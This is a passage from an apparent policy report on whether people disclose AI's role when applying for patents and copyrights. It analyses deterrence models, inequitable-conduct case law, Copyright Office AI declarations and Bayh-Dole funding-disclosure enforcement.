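The same logic applies in the model. Suppose a patent is worth 100, the authority detects 20 percent of hiders, and the sanction is 50. A hider has a one in five chance of losing 150 (the patent and the sanction), so the expected loss is 30. If honest reporters lose 80, everyone hides and expects to lose 30 instead. If the authority lets honest reporters keep slightly more than 70, they do better by telling the truth. People deciding whether to rely on AI still expect to lose almost 30, so the rule discourages them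 about as much as before.

Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of a risky one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants have something to admit and the authority investigates a fifth of applicants, or 200. If the 600 come forward, it can investigate a fifth of the other 400, or 80. It can't stop investigating, because applicants would then gain by hiding again. A small company with one valuable patent might accept a certain loss of somewhat more than 30 to avoid a one in five chance of losing 150.

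The savings shrink if people confess only partly. An applicant might admit that an AI ranked the candidates but leave out that it designed them, so the authority would have to check some of the confessions too. The lower penalty also has to be limited to people who come forward before an investigation finds them. Otherwise they could stay silent and claim it once they were caught.

Using AI to find a drug also isn't a harmful act like dumping waste in a river. If an authority doesn't want to discourage it, keeping the expected loss at 30 has no value in itself, and the authority could let honest reporters keep more. Whether patent law should do so depends on what patents are meant to reward. Judging how well leniency works in practice requires the field evidence on audits and penalties.

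### What heavy sanctions do to honest people

Larger sanctions can harm even people who tell the truth, which the formula doesn't show. Honest people can't be sure that a court will agree with them about what they should have disclosed. Suppose a chemist used AI only to correct the grammar of a patent application, and sees a 2 percent chance that a court would wrongly treat silence about this as deception. Declaring the AI use would raise extra questions and doubts, which the chemist counts as a loss of 3. If the only risk is losing a patent worth 100, silence has an expected loss of 2, so the chemist says nothing. Adding a sanction of 100 raises that expected loss to 4, so the chemist declares the AI use.

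If every applicant reasons this way, the office receives declarations that don't distinguish using AI to check grammar from using it to design molecules. Patent applicants already tend to over-disclose for similar reasons.

Heavy sanctions can also make people avoid learning the facts. In a working paper from the Nottingham School of Economics, Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro modeled an agency that looks for withheld information and fines the companies that withheld it. Stricter enforcement made companies less inclined to report selectively, but it also made them search for less information. A laboratory facing such fines might stop logging what its AI models propose. Penalties for hiding records therefore work better when laboratories also have a duty to keep records.

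The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives the money. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) studies sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are found to have withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of detection, could make sellers disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. In the hide-or-tell model, raising S also raises H. Dye's result holds as long as the expected damages are smaller than the amount the buyer overpaid. A fine that goes to the government should avoid the problem, because it gives buyers no reason to pay more.

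### Reporters who gain by exaggerating

So far the reporter has wanted to understate AI's share, but a company that sells itself to investors as a pioneer of AI drug discovery wants to overstate it. The same inequality applies, with H now standing for the value of a successful exaggeration. Suppose investors value the company at 100 if it claims that AI designed its molecules and at 60 if it admits that its chemists did most of the work. With a sanction of 50, the chance of detection has to reach about 27 percent before telling the truth pays.

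Greater acceptance of AI's role reduces the penalty for admitting that a model designed a molecule, but it doesn't help prevent companies from falsely claiming that one did. It may even increase what they gain from the lie. Detecting this lie also requires different evidence. Proof of renting a model can expose a chemist who denies using AI, but it does little to expose a company that rented one and barely used it.

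A 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a corporate law site, points out that a company may want to show investors the same cash flow it wants to hide from the tax authority. According to the post, doubt about what an audience wants isn't enough by itself to prevent unraveling, because the company can still rank its possible disclosures by how well it expects each to be received. A company that tells the patent office one thing and its shareholders another already knows what each audience wants, and can supply it unless somebody compares the two statements.

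## Has the duty of candor kept patent applicants honest?

Anyone who applies for a US patent owes the patent office a duty of candor. Applicants who deliberately breach it risk a finding of inequitable conduct, which makes the entire patent unenforceable. The rule is much older than AI drug design, so there are decades of cases about who lies to the office and how they get caught.

### What Rule 56 asks for

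Patent lawyers call the duty Rule 56, after section 1.56 of Title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability* applies to the named inventors, the attorneys or agents who handle the application, and anyone else associated with the inventor or owner who is substantively involved in preparing it. They must tell the patent office whatever they know to be material.

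The people who know most about AI's role may fall outside this group. If a data scientist ran the model that designed a chemist's molecule but had nothing to do with the patent application, the data scientist owes the office no duty of candor. The chemist's lawyer owes the duty but can only disclose what the lawyer knows. A separate rule partly closes this gap. Anyone who signs a paper for the office certifies that they have made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The USPTO warned in 2024 that failing to ask questions when circumstances call for it could jeopardize the patent.

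Information is material under Rule 56 if it adds to what the patent office already has and either establishes a prima facie case against a claim or contradicts an argument the applicant has made for the patent. A prima facie case is one that would defeat the claim if the applicant didn't answer it. The office can reject an application that names the wrong inventors, so notes showing that the model produced the whole molecule could be material.

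The duty covers each claim only while it is pending, so a company that learns a year after getting its patent that its patented molecule came from an AI generally has no duty under Rule 56 to disclose this.

Inventors also personally sign an oath, though nobody signs one for the AI. Signers must have read and understood the application and must know about the duty to disclose, but they swear only that they *believe* themselves to be original inventors. A chemist who sincerely thinks that picking a molecule from a list counts as inventing it can sign truthfully, even if a court later disagrees.

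### From bribed witnesses to a "plague"

Judges created the penalty in response to serious frauds. In *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*, Chief Judge Rader (2011) traced it to three Supreme Court decisions. In *Keystone Driller* (1933), a patent owner had paid a man who might have used the invention earlier to sign a false affidavit calling his work an abandoned experiment. In *Precision Instrument* (1945), a company learned that a rival applicant had lied under oath about when he conceived his invention. The company kept quiet, took over his application in a settlement, and then sued others for infringing the resulting patent.

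*Hazel-Atlas* (1944) was about hidden authorship, so it is the closest of the three to the problem of AI. A company's lawyers, facing strong resistance at the patent office, wrote an article praising the invention and got a well-known expert, William Clarke, to publish it as his own. The office granted the patent after the company submitted the article, and the company later paid Clarke $8,000.

In all three cases the Supreme Court denied the patent owner relief only in the lawsuit before it. Lower courts later extended the doctrine to applicants who had merely failed to mention something, and made the penalty the loss of the entire patent. By the mid-1980s the Federal Circuit was sometimes accepting negligence as proof of intent. It counted information as material if a reasonable examiner would probably have considered it important, and it let strong evidence of materiality make up for weak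 evidence of intent.

The judges wanted to encourage full disclosure, but they also gave accused infringers a strong reason to allege deception. An allegation let the accused infringer search the patent owner's files and could disqualify the owner's lawyer from the case. If deception was proven about even one claim, every claim in the patent became unenforceable. In 1988 the Federal Circuit complained that the habit of making these accusations had become "an absolute plague".

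Applicants protected themselves by sending the patent office everything. In one example that the US government gave the court, an applicant submitted nine hundred references without indicating which mattered most. This made it harder for examiners to find the important ones. A heavy penalty for unreported AI use could overwhelm examiners with disclosures in the same way.

### What *Therasense* changed

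The case that narrowed the doctrine concerned a disposable strip for testing blood sugar. By 1997 Abbott had been trying to patent the strip for thirteen years, and examiners had kept rejecting the application because of an earlier Abbott patent. According to that patent, a sensor had a protective membrane "optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood". Abbott's lawyer and its research director told the examiner that year that skilled readers would have understood the membrane to be necessary for whole blood, so a strip without one was new. They did not mention that Abbott had told the European Patent Office the same sentence was "unequivocally clear" and that the membrane was optional.

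In *Therasense v. Becton*, a trial judge held the patent unenforceable. All eleven judges of the Federal Circuit heard the appeal, and the majority sent the case back with a much stricter test. The challenger now has to prove both materiality and intent to deceive by clear and convincing evidence.

The court treats withheld information as material if the patent office would not have allowed the claim had it known about it. This test, called but-for materiality, is narrower than Rule 56, which also covers information that contradicts the applicant's argument but wouldn't have changed the outcome.

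To prove intent, the challenger must show that the applicant knew about the information, knew it was material and deliberately decided to withhold it. Even gross negligence is not enough. Because direct evidence of intent is rare, a court can infer it from circumstances, but only if deceit is "the single most reasonable inference" from the evidence. If an innocent explanation is equally reasonable, the challenger loses. Strong evidence of materiality no longer makes up for weak evidence of intent.

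The majority made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. Such misconduct counts as material even if the office would have granted the patent anyway. Failing to disclose an earlier publication never qualifies.

Judge Bryson, one of four judges who dissented on materiality in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co.*, argued that the new test gave applicants too little incentive to obey Rule 56. Suppose an applicant knows a fact that would stop the office from granting the patent. The applicant gets no patent by disclosing the fact, or by hiding it and getting caught, though getting caught also means some legal fees and perhaps the loss of related patents. Hiding it successfully means a patent, so the applicant has little to lose by trying. In the hide-or-tell model, T is zero and S is small.

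Judge O'Malley thought both sides were too rigid and wanted to let trial judges choose a milder penalty, such as striking down only some of the claims. A milder penalty might have reduced over-disclosure, since applicants feared losing the whole patent, but the majority kept the penalty as it was.

USPTO's *Revision of the Duty To Disclose Information in Patent Applications* (2016) proposed bringing the patent office's Rule 56 into line with the court's rule, but in June 2026 Rule 56 still had its older, broader definition. An applicant can therefore break Rule 56 without risking the patent.

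Abbott didn't benefit much from the new test. In 2012 the trial judge applied it and found inequitable conduct again.

### Fewer accusations, and very few findings

The *Therasense* majority cited an estimate that 80 percent of patent infringement cases included an accusation of inequitable conduct. In *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, Rantanen (2013) traced the figure to a 1988 position paper that contained no data. He then counted the lawsuits in which a defendant's answer used the term "inequitable conduct."

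| Year | Share of cases mentioning inequitable conduct | Cases mentioning it | All patent cases with an answer on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26% | 60 | 233 |
| 2008 | 41% | 863 | 2,093 |
| 2010 | 35% | 741 | 2,094 |
| 2011 | 29% | 706 | 2,453 |
| 2012 | 21% | 698 | 3,277 |

The share fell by half between 2008 and 2012, but *Therasense* can't explain all of that. The decline began before 2011, possibly because a 2009 decision, *Exergen*, had required accusers to give specifics. From 2011 to 2012, the number of cases with an accusation hardly changed, while the total rose by a third. A new law had restricted suits against many companies at once, which probably split some large cases into several small ones. Rantanen warned that the whole pattern might be random variation. He also noticed that some answers mentioned inequitable conduct only in passing, without alleging facts.

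Findings of inequitable conduct were always rare. The Federal Circuit made about two and a half final findings a year between 1983 and 2010. In *Inequitable Conduct and Invalidation of Patents*, Tu, Leadmon and colleagues (2023) counted 125 rulings on the issue from late 2004 to 2021. The court found misconduct in 36 of them, and the owners lost 75 patents as a result. Findings about products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fell from an average of 2.25 a year in 2004–2011 to 0.60 a year in 2012–2021.

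The stricter test is the obvious explanation for the drop, though applicants may also have become more careful, or better at hiding misconduct. These counts can't distinguish between the possibilities, because courts only examine patents that someone disputes. By a common estimate, only one or two percent of US patents are litigated, and the worst cases may settle before a judge rules. Tu and colleagues say that nobody knows how common the misconduct is.

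In *Unenforceability*, Petherbridge, Rantanen and Wagner compared patents that courts had held unenforceable with several other types of patents and concluded that the doctrine was probably working better than its critics supposed. Their comparison is evidence about whether courts punish the right patents, but it doesn't show how many dishonest applicants courts miss.

### How applicants still get caught

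Some owners have lost patents even under the stricter test. In *Energy Heating v. Heat On-The-Fly* (2018), the applicant had not told the patent office about 61 earlier sales and public uses of the invention (Finnegan, 2021). In August 2025, a Delaware court held a Lindis Biotech patent unenforceable (Wilson Sonsini, *Inventor's Failure to Provide Material Information to the USPTO*, 2025).

In *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (Reyna, 2021), the Federal Circuit upheld the loss of a patent by a company that had told two agencies different things about the injectable adrenaline it wanted to sell. Belcher told the FDA that the drug's acidity range was an old one, which helped to get the product approved quickly. It told the patent office that the same range was a critical improvement, and its chief science officer withheld what he knew about earlier products.

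In *Belcher*, as in *Therasense*, the challenger found the contradiction in papers the company had written for another authority. Heat On-The-Fly's earlier customers presumably knew about the 61 jobs. The patent office had none of this information when it examined the applications. Tu and colleagues recommend that the FDA and the patent office share what applicants tell them. Sharing might also help reveal AI's role in discovering a drug, if the company described its discovery process more frankly to one agency than to the other.

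Accusations of inequitable conduct often fail, too. In *Global Tubing v. Tenaris*, a recent example from Crowell & Moring's *What U.S. Patent Holders Need to Know About Inequitable Conduct Right Now* (2026), the Federal Circuit threw out a finding of inequitable conduct because the trial judge had decided a disputed question of intent without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected General Electric's argument that a competitor had deceived the patent office by naming three people who had not really collaborated.

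### Hiding a colleague

Most of these cases are about hidden documents, sales or experiments. Some are about hidden people, and these are the best precedents for a hidden AI.

PerSeptive Biosystems had patents on porous particles that separate proteins quickly. It had worked on the particles with Polymer Laboratories, a British company that manufactured them, but the patents listed only three people from PerSeptive's side as inventors. The trial judge found that the three had misled the patent office about the collaboration. In *PerSeptive Biosystems v. Pharmacia Biotech* (2000), the Federal Circuit agreed that the patents were unenforceable.

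The court didn't decide whether anyone at Polymer Laboratories was an inventor. It reasoned that inventorship is a critical requirement for a patent, so a false account of who did what is material even if the list of inventors turns out to be right. An examiner needs an accurate account to judge whether the list is correct.

*Frank's Casing Crew v. PMR Technologies* (2002) concerned a method of joining lengths of oil-field pipe. The two named inventors had deliberately concealed that a third man, Coone, helped conceive it. The Federal Circuit held that their deception made the patent unenforceable, even by Coone, who had done nothing wrong. Adding a missing inventor's name afterward therefore doesn't make a patent enforceable if the applicants left the name off in order to deceive.

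Both decisions came before *Therasense*, but a recent case shows that courts can still punish this kind of concealment. Inline Plastics makes food containers with a tear-off strip that shows whether the package has been opened. It developed them with a consulting firm called 4Sight. In 2018 it sued a competitor, Lacerta, over five patents. After a trial without a jury, the judge found in November 2025 that two 4Sight consultants, Stuart Leslie and Richard Curtiss, were joint inventors and that Inline had left them off the patents on purpose. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Development Partner You Didn't Want to Name* explains that the two consultants had come up with the tear strip. All five patents became unenforceable.

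The judge had no confession and, according to Crowell & Moring, relied on the timing of events, the fact that Inline stopped contacting the consultants before it filed, and her disbelief of key witnesses. She rejected a separate accusation about an earlier publication because Lacerta had not proved but-for materiality or identified the person who meant to deceive.

The case may not be over. *Plastics Co. Wants Inequitable Conduct Ruling Undone* (Weld, 2026) reported in May that Inline had asked the judge to reverse her ruling, citing "manifest factual and legal errors".

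### Would these cases catch a hidden AI?

The duty of candor has only partly kept patent applicants honest. The law allows Coone, the 4Sight consultants and Polymer Laboratories' employees to be inventors, but not an AI, so an application that leaves out an AI omits no inventor. To use these cases, a challenger would have to show that the applicant lied about the human's contribution by claiming that the chemist conceived something the chemist did not.

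*PerSeptive* seems the most helpful precedent because it treats a misleading account of the work as material even when the list of inventors is correct, but its reasoning depends on the older standard. After *Therasense*, the challenger has to show that the patent office would have refused the patent if it had known the truth. If the chemist redesigned the AI's molecule, the office would probably have granted the patent anyway, so hiding the AI's role would not be material. If the chemist typed in a goal and took the top result, the office might have refused, but the current guidance leaves this unclear.

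The exception for egregious misconduct might cover applicants who hide an AI's role. An inventor's declaration is a sworn or equivalent statement, so a chemist who signs one knowing that an AI had the whole idea has arguably filed an unmistakably false affidavit. No court seems to have applied the exception to such a case. The chemist's obvious defense would be that the patent office itself calls AI a tool, so they believed in good faith that they had invented the molecule they used it to find. If that explanation is about as reasonable as deceit, the challenger can't prove intent. An email telling staff not to mention the model in the laboratory notebook would greatly weaken this defense.

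The bigger difference is that an omitted human contributor is easier to detect than an omitted AI. A person left off a valuable patent has good reason to complain, because in US law each joint inventor starts out as a co-owner of the entire patent. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), the accused company found an omitted inventor of a surgical instrument, bought a license from him and got the infringement suit dismissed. An accused infringer can also call such a person as a witness. An AI has no ownership share to license, will never complain about credit, and cannot testify about who had the idea.

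The people around the AI can testify, though. The chemist's data scientist might leave for a competitor, and the firm that rented out the model might have kept records. Without such a lead, an accusation of inequitable conduct is hard to bring. Courts require it to specify the "who, what, when, where, and how" of the deception from the start, but the best evidence is usually in the patent owner's files, which the accuser sees only later. Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 case, *Equil v. Akamai*, in which the judge dismissed the accusation at this early stage.

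Drug patents are a partial exception to the low odds. Generic manufacturers have a strong financial reason to attack a successful drug's patents and enough money to investigate. The chemist is therefore more likely to face questions about AI's role in the molecule than someone who patents an AI-designed bottle cap.

### Correcting the record

Applicants who named the wrong inventors can usually correct the list, even after the patent issues. IPDE, a blog about patent litigation in Delaware, gives this as a reason inventorship rarely affects the substance of a lawsuit. But this correction requires another person to name, so it can't save a claim that only an AI conceived.

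In 2011, Congress created a broader way to disclose information late, called supplemental examination. A patent's owner sends the patent office information that the office should have considered the first time. If the information raises a substantial new question about the patent, the office reexamines it. A patent that survives is generally safe from charges of inequitable conduct over that information. This protection applies only if the owner finishes the process before suing anyone for infringement, and only if no challenger had already made a detailed accusation in court. If the office finds signs of material fraud, it must refer the matter to the Attorney General.

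This safe harbor suits an owner who forgot to mention an article that turns out not to matter much. It offers little to a company whose molecule came entirely from an AI, because a truthful submission would put the patent at risk. Patent owners have not used the procedure much even for ordinary omissions, probably filing no more than a few dozen requests a year.

### Who enforces the duty?

The patent office mostly leaves it to the courts to judge whether an applicant meant to deceive. Its examination manual explains that courts are better placed to do this because they can compel evidence and watch witnesses under cross-examination. Rule 56 forbids the office to grant a patent if the applicant committed fraud or deliberately violated the duty of candor, but examiners don't investigate whether applicants have done so.

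The office can also discipline the lawyers and patent agents who practice before it, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to exclusion. This could matter for disclosure of AI's role, because a lawyer works on many applications and could lose their license, while a chemist may apply for only one important patent. But much of the office's disciplinary work concerns neglected clients, or lawyers whom a state has already punished. Before the office could discipline a lawyer for hiding an AI's role, it would have to find out about that role.

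That leaves competitors as the main enforcers. They can be thorough, but they are slow. Seven years passed between Inline's lawsuit and the ruling against its patents. Competitors also have no reason to investigate a patent that doesn't get in their way. The duty is therefore weakest for the great majority of applications, which nobody will ever litigate, and these are where the patent office most needs the applicant's help.

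### Do applicants have to report AI use now?

No rule requires a US patent applicant to state that AI helped with an invention. The question looked more open in 2024, when the patent office wrote that evidence that an AI had made a named inventor's contribution could be material. National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* found that guidance ambivalent and concluded that it was too early to say whether applicants had to disclose an AI's contribution. The 2025 guidance withdrew the entire 2024 document but didn't change Rule 56. If the chemist knows facts showing that no named person conceived a claim, it is still hard to call those facts immaterial.

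In 2026 practitioners have mostly argued about what the duty covers and how much checking it requires. If the chemist's model finds a 2009 article describing a nearly identical molecule, then on Akopyan's reading the chemist must disclose the article, just as if a librarian had found it, but need not disclose the use of AI itself. This reading avoids many useless statements about AI use, but the patent office then learns about AI's role only in the rare case where that role itself defeats a claim.

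Other lawyers are more worried about inventorship. IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026) notes that a patent can now fail because the owner honestly cannot locate a missing inventor (*Fortress Iron*) or because the owner hid one (*Inline Plastics*), and predicts that this will make applications more expensive to prepare. Crowell & Moring advise companies to identify every inventor while the application is pending. Neither warning is specifically about AI, but a lawyer who follows them will have to ask what the model did in order to work out what the people contributed.

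The lawyer can then keep the answers in a confidential file and tell the patent office nothing about the AI, provided that someone named on the form conceived each claim. But if a court later finds inequitable conduct, that finding can help prove that the client used the lawyer's services to commit fraud, and a rival could then demand to read the file.

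## Are other rules on declaring origins obeyed?

US patent applicants don't have to say that they used AI, but people who register a copyright must declare any AI-generated material in the work. That makes copyright one of the few fields where an authority already counts declarations about AI. A much older rule requires patent owners to say who paid for the research if an invention was made with US public money. Outsiders can find some of the cases in which they didn't.

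### What copyright applicants have to declare

An author owns the copyright in a poem as soon as they write it down. Registration is optional, but owners of American works need it before they can sue for infringement. To get statutory damages (sums set by law that don't require proof of loss) or their lawyers' fees, they generally need to have registered before the infringement began. An inaccurate application therefore puts these benefits at risk, but not the copyright itself.

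The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content in the work and briefly explain what the human author contributed. If the AI's part is more than *de minimis*, or trivial, they must exclude it from their claim, which takes only a few words in one field of the form.

The US Copyright Office treats a prompt much like instructions to a commissioned artist. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, nobody owns a copyright in the rhymes and words, because the chatbot determined them. People can still claim copyright in what they wrote themselves, in a creative arrangement of AI material, or in substantial changes they made to it.

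Applicants who aren't sure what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated material. The Office then contacts them, and sometimes tells them they have nothing to exclude. This seems sensible, since confused applicants can tell the truth without first answering a hard legal question.

A novelist who used AI to draw a few chapter ornaments loses almost nothing by admitting it, but someone whose most valuable material came from AI loses much more.

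### Thaler, Kashtanova and Allen

Stephen Thaler, who lost his patent applications by naming an AI as the inventor, also failed to get copyright for a picture. The Copyright Office refused his 2018 application because it described the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Legis1 reported, so a work made entirely by AI has no US copyright unless Congress changes the law. The case did not settle how much a human has to add to get copyright.

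Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images* reports that when Kashtanova applied to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, she listed herself as the author of a "comic book" and did not mention the image generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the work, and soon afterward learned from her own social media posts how she had made the pictures.

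In October 2022 the Office told her it would cancel the registration unless she could show that a human had created the work. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*, her lawyer replied that Midjourney was merely a tool or, alternatively, that she had selected and arranged the text and images. The Office accepted the second argument. In February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covered the text and the arrangement but not the individual images.

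The Office imposed no further penalty on Kashtanova, so she ended up roughly where full disclosure would have put her. That was probably fair, because she had applied before the Office published its guidance on AI. But if every discovered omission ended this way, applicants would have little to lose by not disclosing their use of AI.

Some applicants won't accept partial protection. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He altered the image in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software and applied to register the result. The U.S. Copyright Office found out that he had used AI and asked him to exclude the part Midjourney had generated. When he declined, it refused the application. In the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argue that he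 could probably have registered the work if he had agreed.

This is true, but a registration limited to the retouching might not have been worth much to Allen. Other people could have copied the underlying picture, which is presumably what the judges at the fair had admired. He sued in September 2024. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision by the end of September 2026, and in July Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as undecided. If Allen wins, applicants who write long series of prompts may have much less to declare.

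### When a false application costs the registration

The US Copyright Office can cancel a registration if the applicant left out information essential to judging the claim. Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), in *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, note that the duty to disclose AI also applies to existing registrations. Owners can correct these by filing a supplementary registration. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is a crime, though the maximum fine is only $2,500.

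Separately, section 411(b) of the Copyright Act lets a court disregard a registration if the applicant included information they knew was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. The owner then has no valid registration to support the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court interpreted "knowing" generously in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs with one application. The rules allowed this only if it had published them together, and it hadn't, because it had reserved some for particular customers. H&M, which a jury had found liable for copying one of the designs, argued that Unicolors knew the application was wrong because it knew when it had released each design.

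The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Unicolors knew the facts but may not have known that the law required designs in one application to be published together, and the majority held that a good-faith mistake of law protects a registration just as a mistake of fact does. The Court added that judges don't have to believe everyone who claims ignorance. They can consider how complicated the rule was and how experienced the applicant was, and can treat willful blindness as knowledge.

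An illustrator who doesn't disclose the AI is therefore fairly safe if she sincerely believes that eighty rounds of prompting made her the author of the image, but a publisher whose lawyers circulated a memo about the 2023 guidance is not. Like the test for inequitable conduct in patent law, this rule protects honest people but also helps dishonest applicants whose files contain no evidence that they knew the AI should be disclosed.

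The second condition in section 411(b) creates another doubt, because if Kashtanova had told the truth at the start, the Office might have registered a narrower claim instead of refusing her application. It did register a narrower claim once it knew, but it refused Allen when he insisted on claiming everything. Judges have to ask the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, whether it would have refused. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, the current Register, Perlmutter (2026), told senators that the Office had answered seven such requests in two years. Those requests can concern any kind of misstatement, so fewer than seven may have been about AI.

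### Are 7,000 declarations a plausible number?

By May 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which the applicant had excluded AI-generated material, according to Perlmutter. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reported only "hundreds" in January 2025, and Schliep's *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (2026) reported 6,000 in April 2026.

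The 7,000 registrations that declared AI material are still a small share of the total. The Copyright Office registered 415,780 claims in the 2025 fiscal year. At that rate, it would have registered about 1.3 million between the March 2023 guidance and Perlmutter's testimony, so about 0.5% declared AI material. Even if all 7,000 came after January 2025, the share since then would be only a little over 1%.

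For comparison, the music service Deezer said in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Most people who upload such tracks probably never register them, so a third of copyright applications should not be expected to mention AI. Many applicants also have nothing to declare. Some register older works or photographs made without AI. The duty covers only AI material that ends up in the finished work, so a novelist who tested plot ideas with a chatbot but wrote every sentence does not have to declare it.

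Still, one percent looks low. If one registered claim in twenty contained more than trivial AI material, applicants would have to make about 21,000 declarations a year, roughly three times the total the Office has ever received. I suspect many applicants aren't declaring, but I can't tell from the count how many are hiding their use of AI and how many have never heard of the rule.

The US Copyright Office has little chance of finding out when an applicant doesn't disclose the use of AI. It generally accepts the facts in an application unless they are implausible or conflict with other information, according to a legal article on Mondaq, and it doesn't usually investigate. It found out that Kashtanova had used Midjourney because she had talked about it in public. If an illustrator never mentions using AI, the examiner has no reason to ask.

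### Inventions made with public money

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with US government funding. The owner must disclose each invention to the agency that funded it, normally within two months after an inventor reports it in writing to the organization's patent staff. If the owner applies for a patent, it must state in the application that government money supported the invention and that the government has certain rights in the invention.

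These rights include a free license for the government's own use. In some circumstances the agency can also make the owner license the invention to other companies, for instance if the owner isn't trying to bring it to market. No agency used this second power in the act's first four decades. An owner who discloses therefore keeps the patent but has to fill in some forms and accept a fairly remote risk of forced licensing, while an owner who fails to disclose can lose title to the invention.

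Patent owners have often left out required information, even though the hide-or-tell model implies that they should comply, since they lose little by being honest and risk the whole patent if they aren't. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed more than 2,000 patents issued in 1997. It found that the databases of the government's licenses were inaccurate and incomplete, with some inventions missing entirely. Contractors and universities were failing to comply with the reporting rules, though the agencies' own poor record-keeping must explain part of the errors and gaps.

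Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many inventions are missing from both. In a hypothetical example, an agency has disclosure forms for 700 inventions, and a search finds 800 patents that acknowledge its funding. If 560 inventions are on both lists, the search found 80 percent of the disclosed inventions. If it also found 80 percent of the undisclosed ones, there are about 1,000 inventions in total. The two lists together contain 940, so about 60 are on neither. This estimate is probably too low, because an owner who forgets the form is more likely than others to forget the statement in the patent.

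To find the inventions that are on neither list, an investigator needs a record that the owner didn't write. The funding agency keeps one for each grant, with its date, its purpose and usually the name of the lead scientist. Patents name their inventors, so an investigator can look for patents by the same people on the same subject in the years after a grant and check whether they mention the funding. Scientific papers also help, because researchers who leave a grant out of a patent often thank the funder in an article about the same experiment.

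In 2020, Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, examined 126 patents and 154 applications from the vaccine company Moderna. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had awarded Moderna about $25 million in 2013 for work on messenger RNA. The group found that none of the patents or applications acknowledged federal funding, although it had evidence that several of the inventions came from research DARPA had paid for. DARPA responded that it was looking into which patents, if any, its money had supported.

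This does not establish an omission rate of 100 percent, because Moderna also had plenty of private money and many of the 126 patents may owe nothing to DARPA. The act covers an invention only if somebody conceived it, or first made it work, while doing the funded research. A match between a grant and a patent is a good reason to ask the company whether that happened, but someone still has to read the laboratory records to find out.

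### The gas mask

The best-known forfeiture under these rules involved a small company, Campbell Plastics. It had a contract from 1992 to develop parts of a protective mask for Army aircrew, and it devised a way to join the parts by sonic welding. The contract required the company to report inventions on a particular form. It never reported the welding method on that form, but it patented the method in 1999 and acknowledged in the patent that the government had a license.

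The Army demanded title to Campbell Plastics' invention. The company replied that its progress reports and drawings had shown the Army everything and that the Army had suffered no harm. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), the Federal Circuit sided with the Army. It held that the contract required disclosure in one easily recognized form, so information scattered over years of paperwork didn't qualify. It also held that the Army didn't have to prove harm.

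Campbell Plastics doesn't seem to have been cheating, since its patent mentioned the government's license. Owners who never mention public money are harder to find and so less likely to lose anything. Agencies also have reason to hold back, because they fund research so that somebody will develop the results, and taking a patent from a university that is trying to license it can defeat that purpose.

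Only the government can enforce the Bayh-Dole rules. In *Central Admixture v. Advanced Cardiac Solutions* (2007), a company accused of infringement argued that the patent's owner had no title because the rules had not been followed. The Federal Circuit ruled that such failures only give the government the option to take title, which it had not done. This excludes competitors, who have the strongest motive to look for violations and who do most of the work of exposing inequitable conduct.

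### What would carry over to AI

Partial protection means that applicants lose much less by being honest, and it is probably the main reason thousands of copyright applicants have declared AI material at all. It helps people like Allen less, and a chemist who could patent only a small change to an AI's molecule would face the same problem. Bayh-Dole owners give up less by disclosing than either of them, yet many still fail to report, which suggests that a lot of omissions come from neglect. A reminder when the form is due might prevent more of these omissions than a bigger sanction.

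The threat of forfeiting a patent seems to add little when agencies hardly ever carry it out. Even owners who take the threat seriously can see that agencies rarely check for violations. Smaller penalties that agencies routinely imposed, such as a fee for late disclosure, might change more behavior than the loss of a patent every decade or so.

Anyone who wants to measure hidden AI use will also need a second record to check declarations against. The Copyright Office has only the applicant's word and press reports, so it can count the applicants who declare AI use but not those who omit it. An AI provider's logs would be the nearest equivalent to a grant file. But a grant is usually public, and the agency records it before the invention is made. The logs are private, and the provider may have deleted them by the time someone asks for them.

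## Do researchers disclose AI use in papers and grant applications?

The US Copyright Office usually has only the applicant's word about AI, but a journal can also use software to search the manuscript for signs that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, wrote some of the text. Such searches find many more papers with AI-written text than papers that disclose it. Not all of this undisclosed use broke a rule, because many journals don't require authors to disclose light editing with AI.

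### What the rules require

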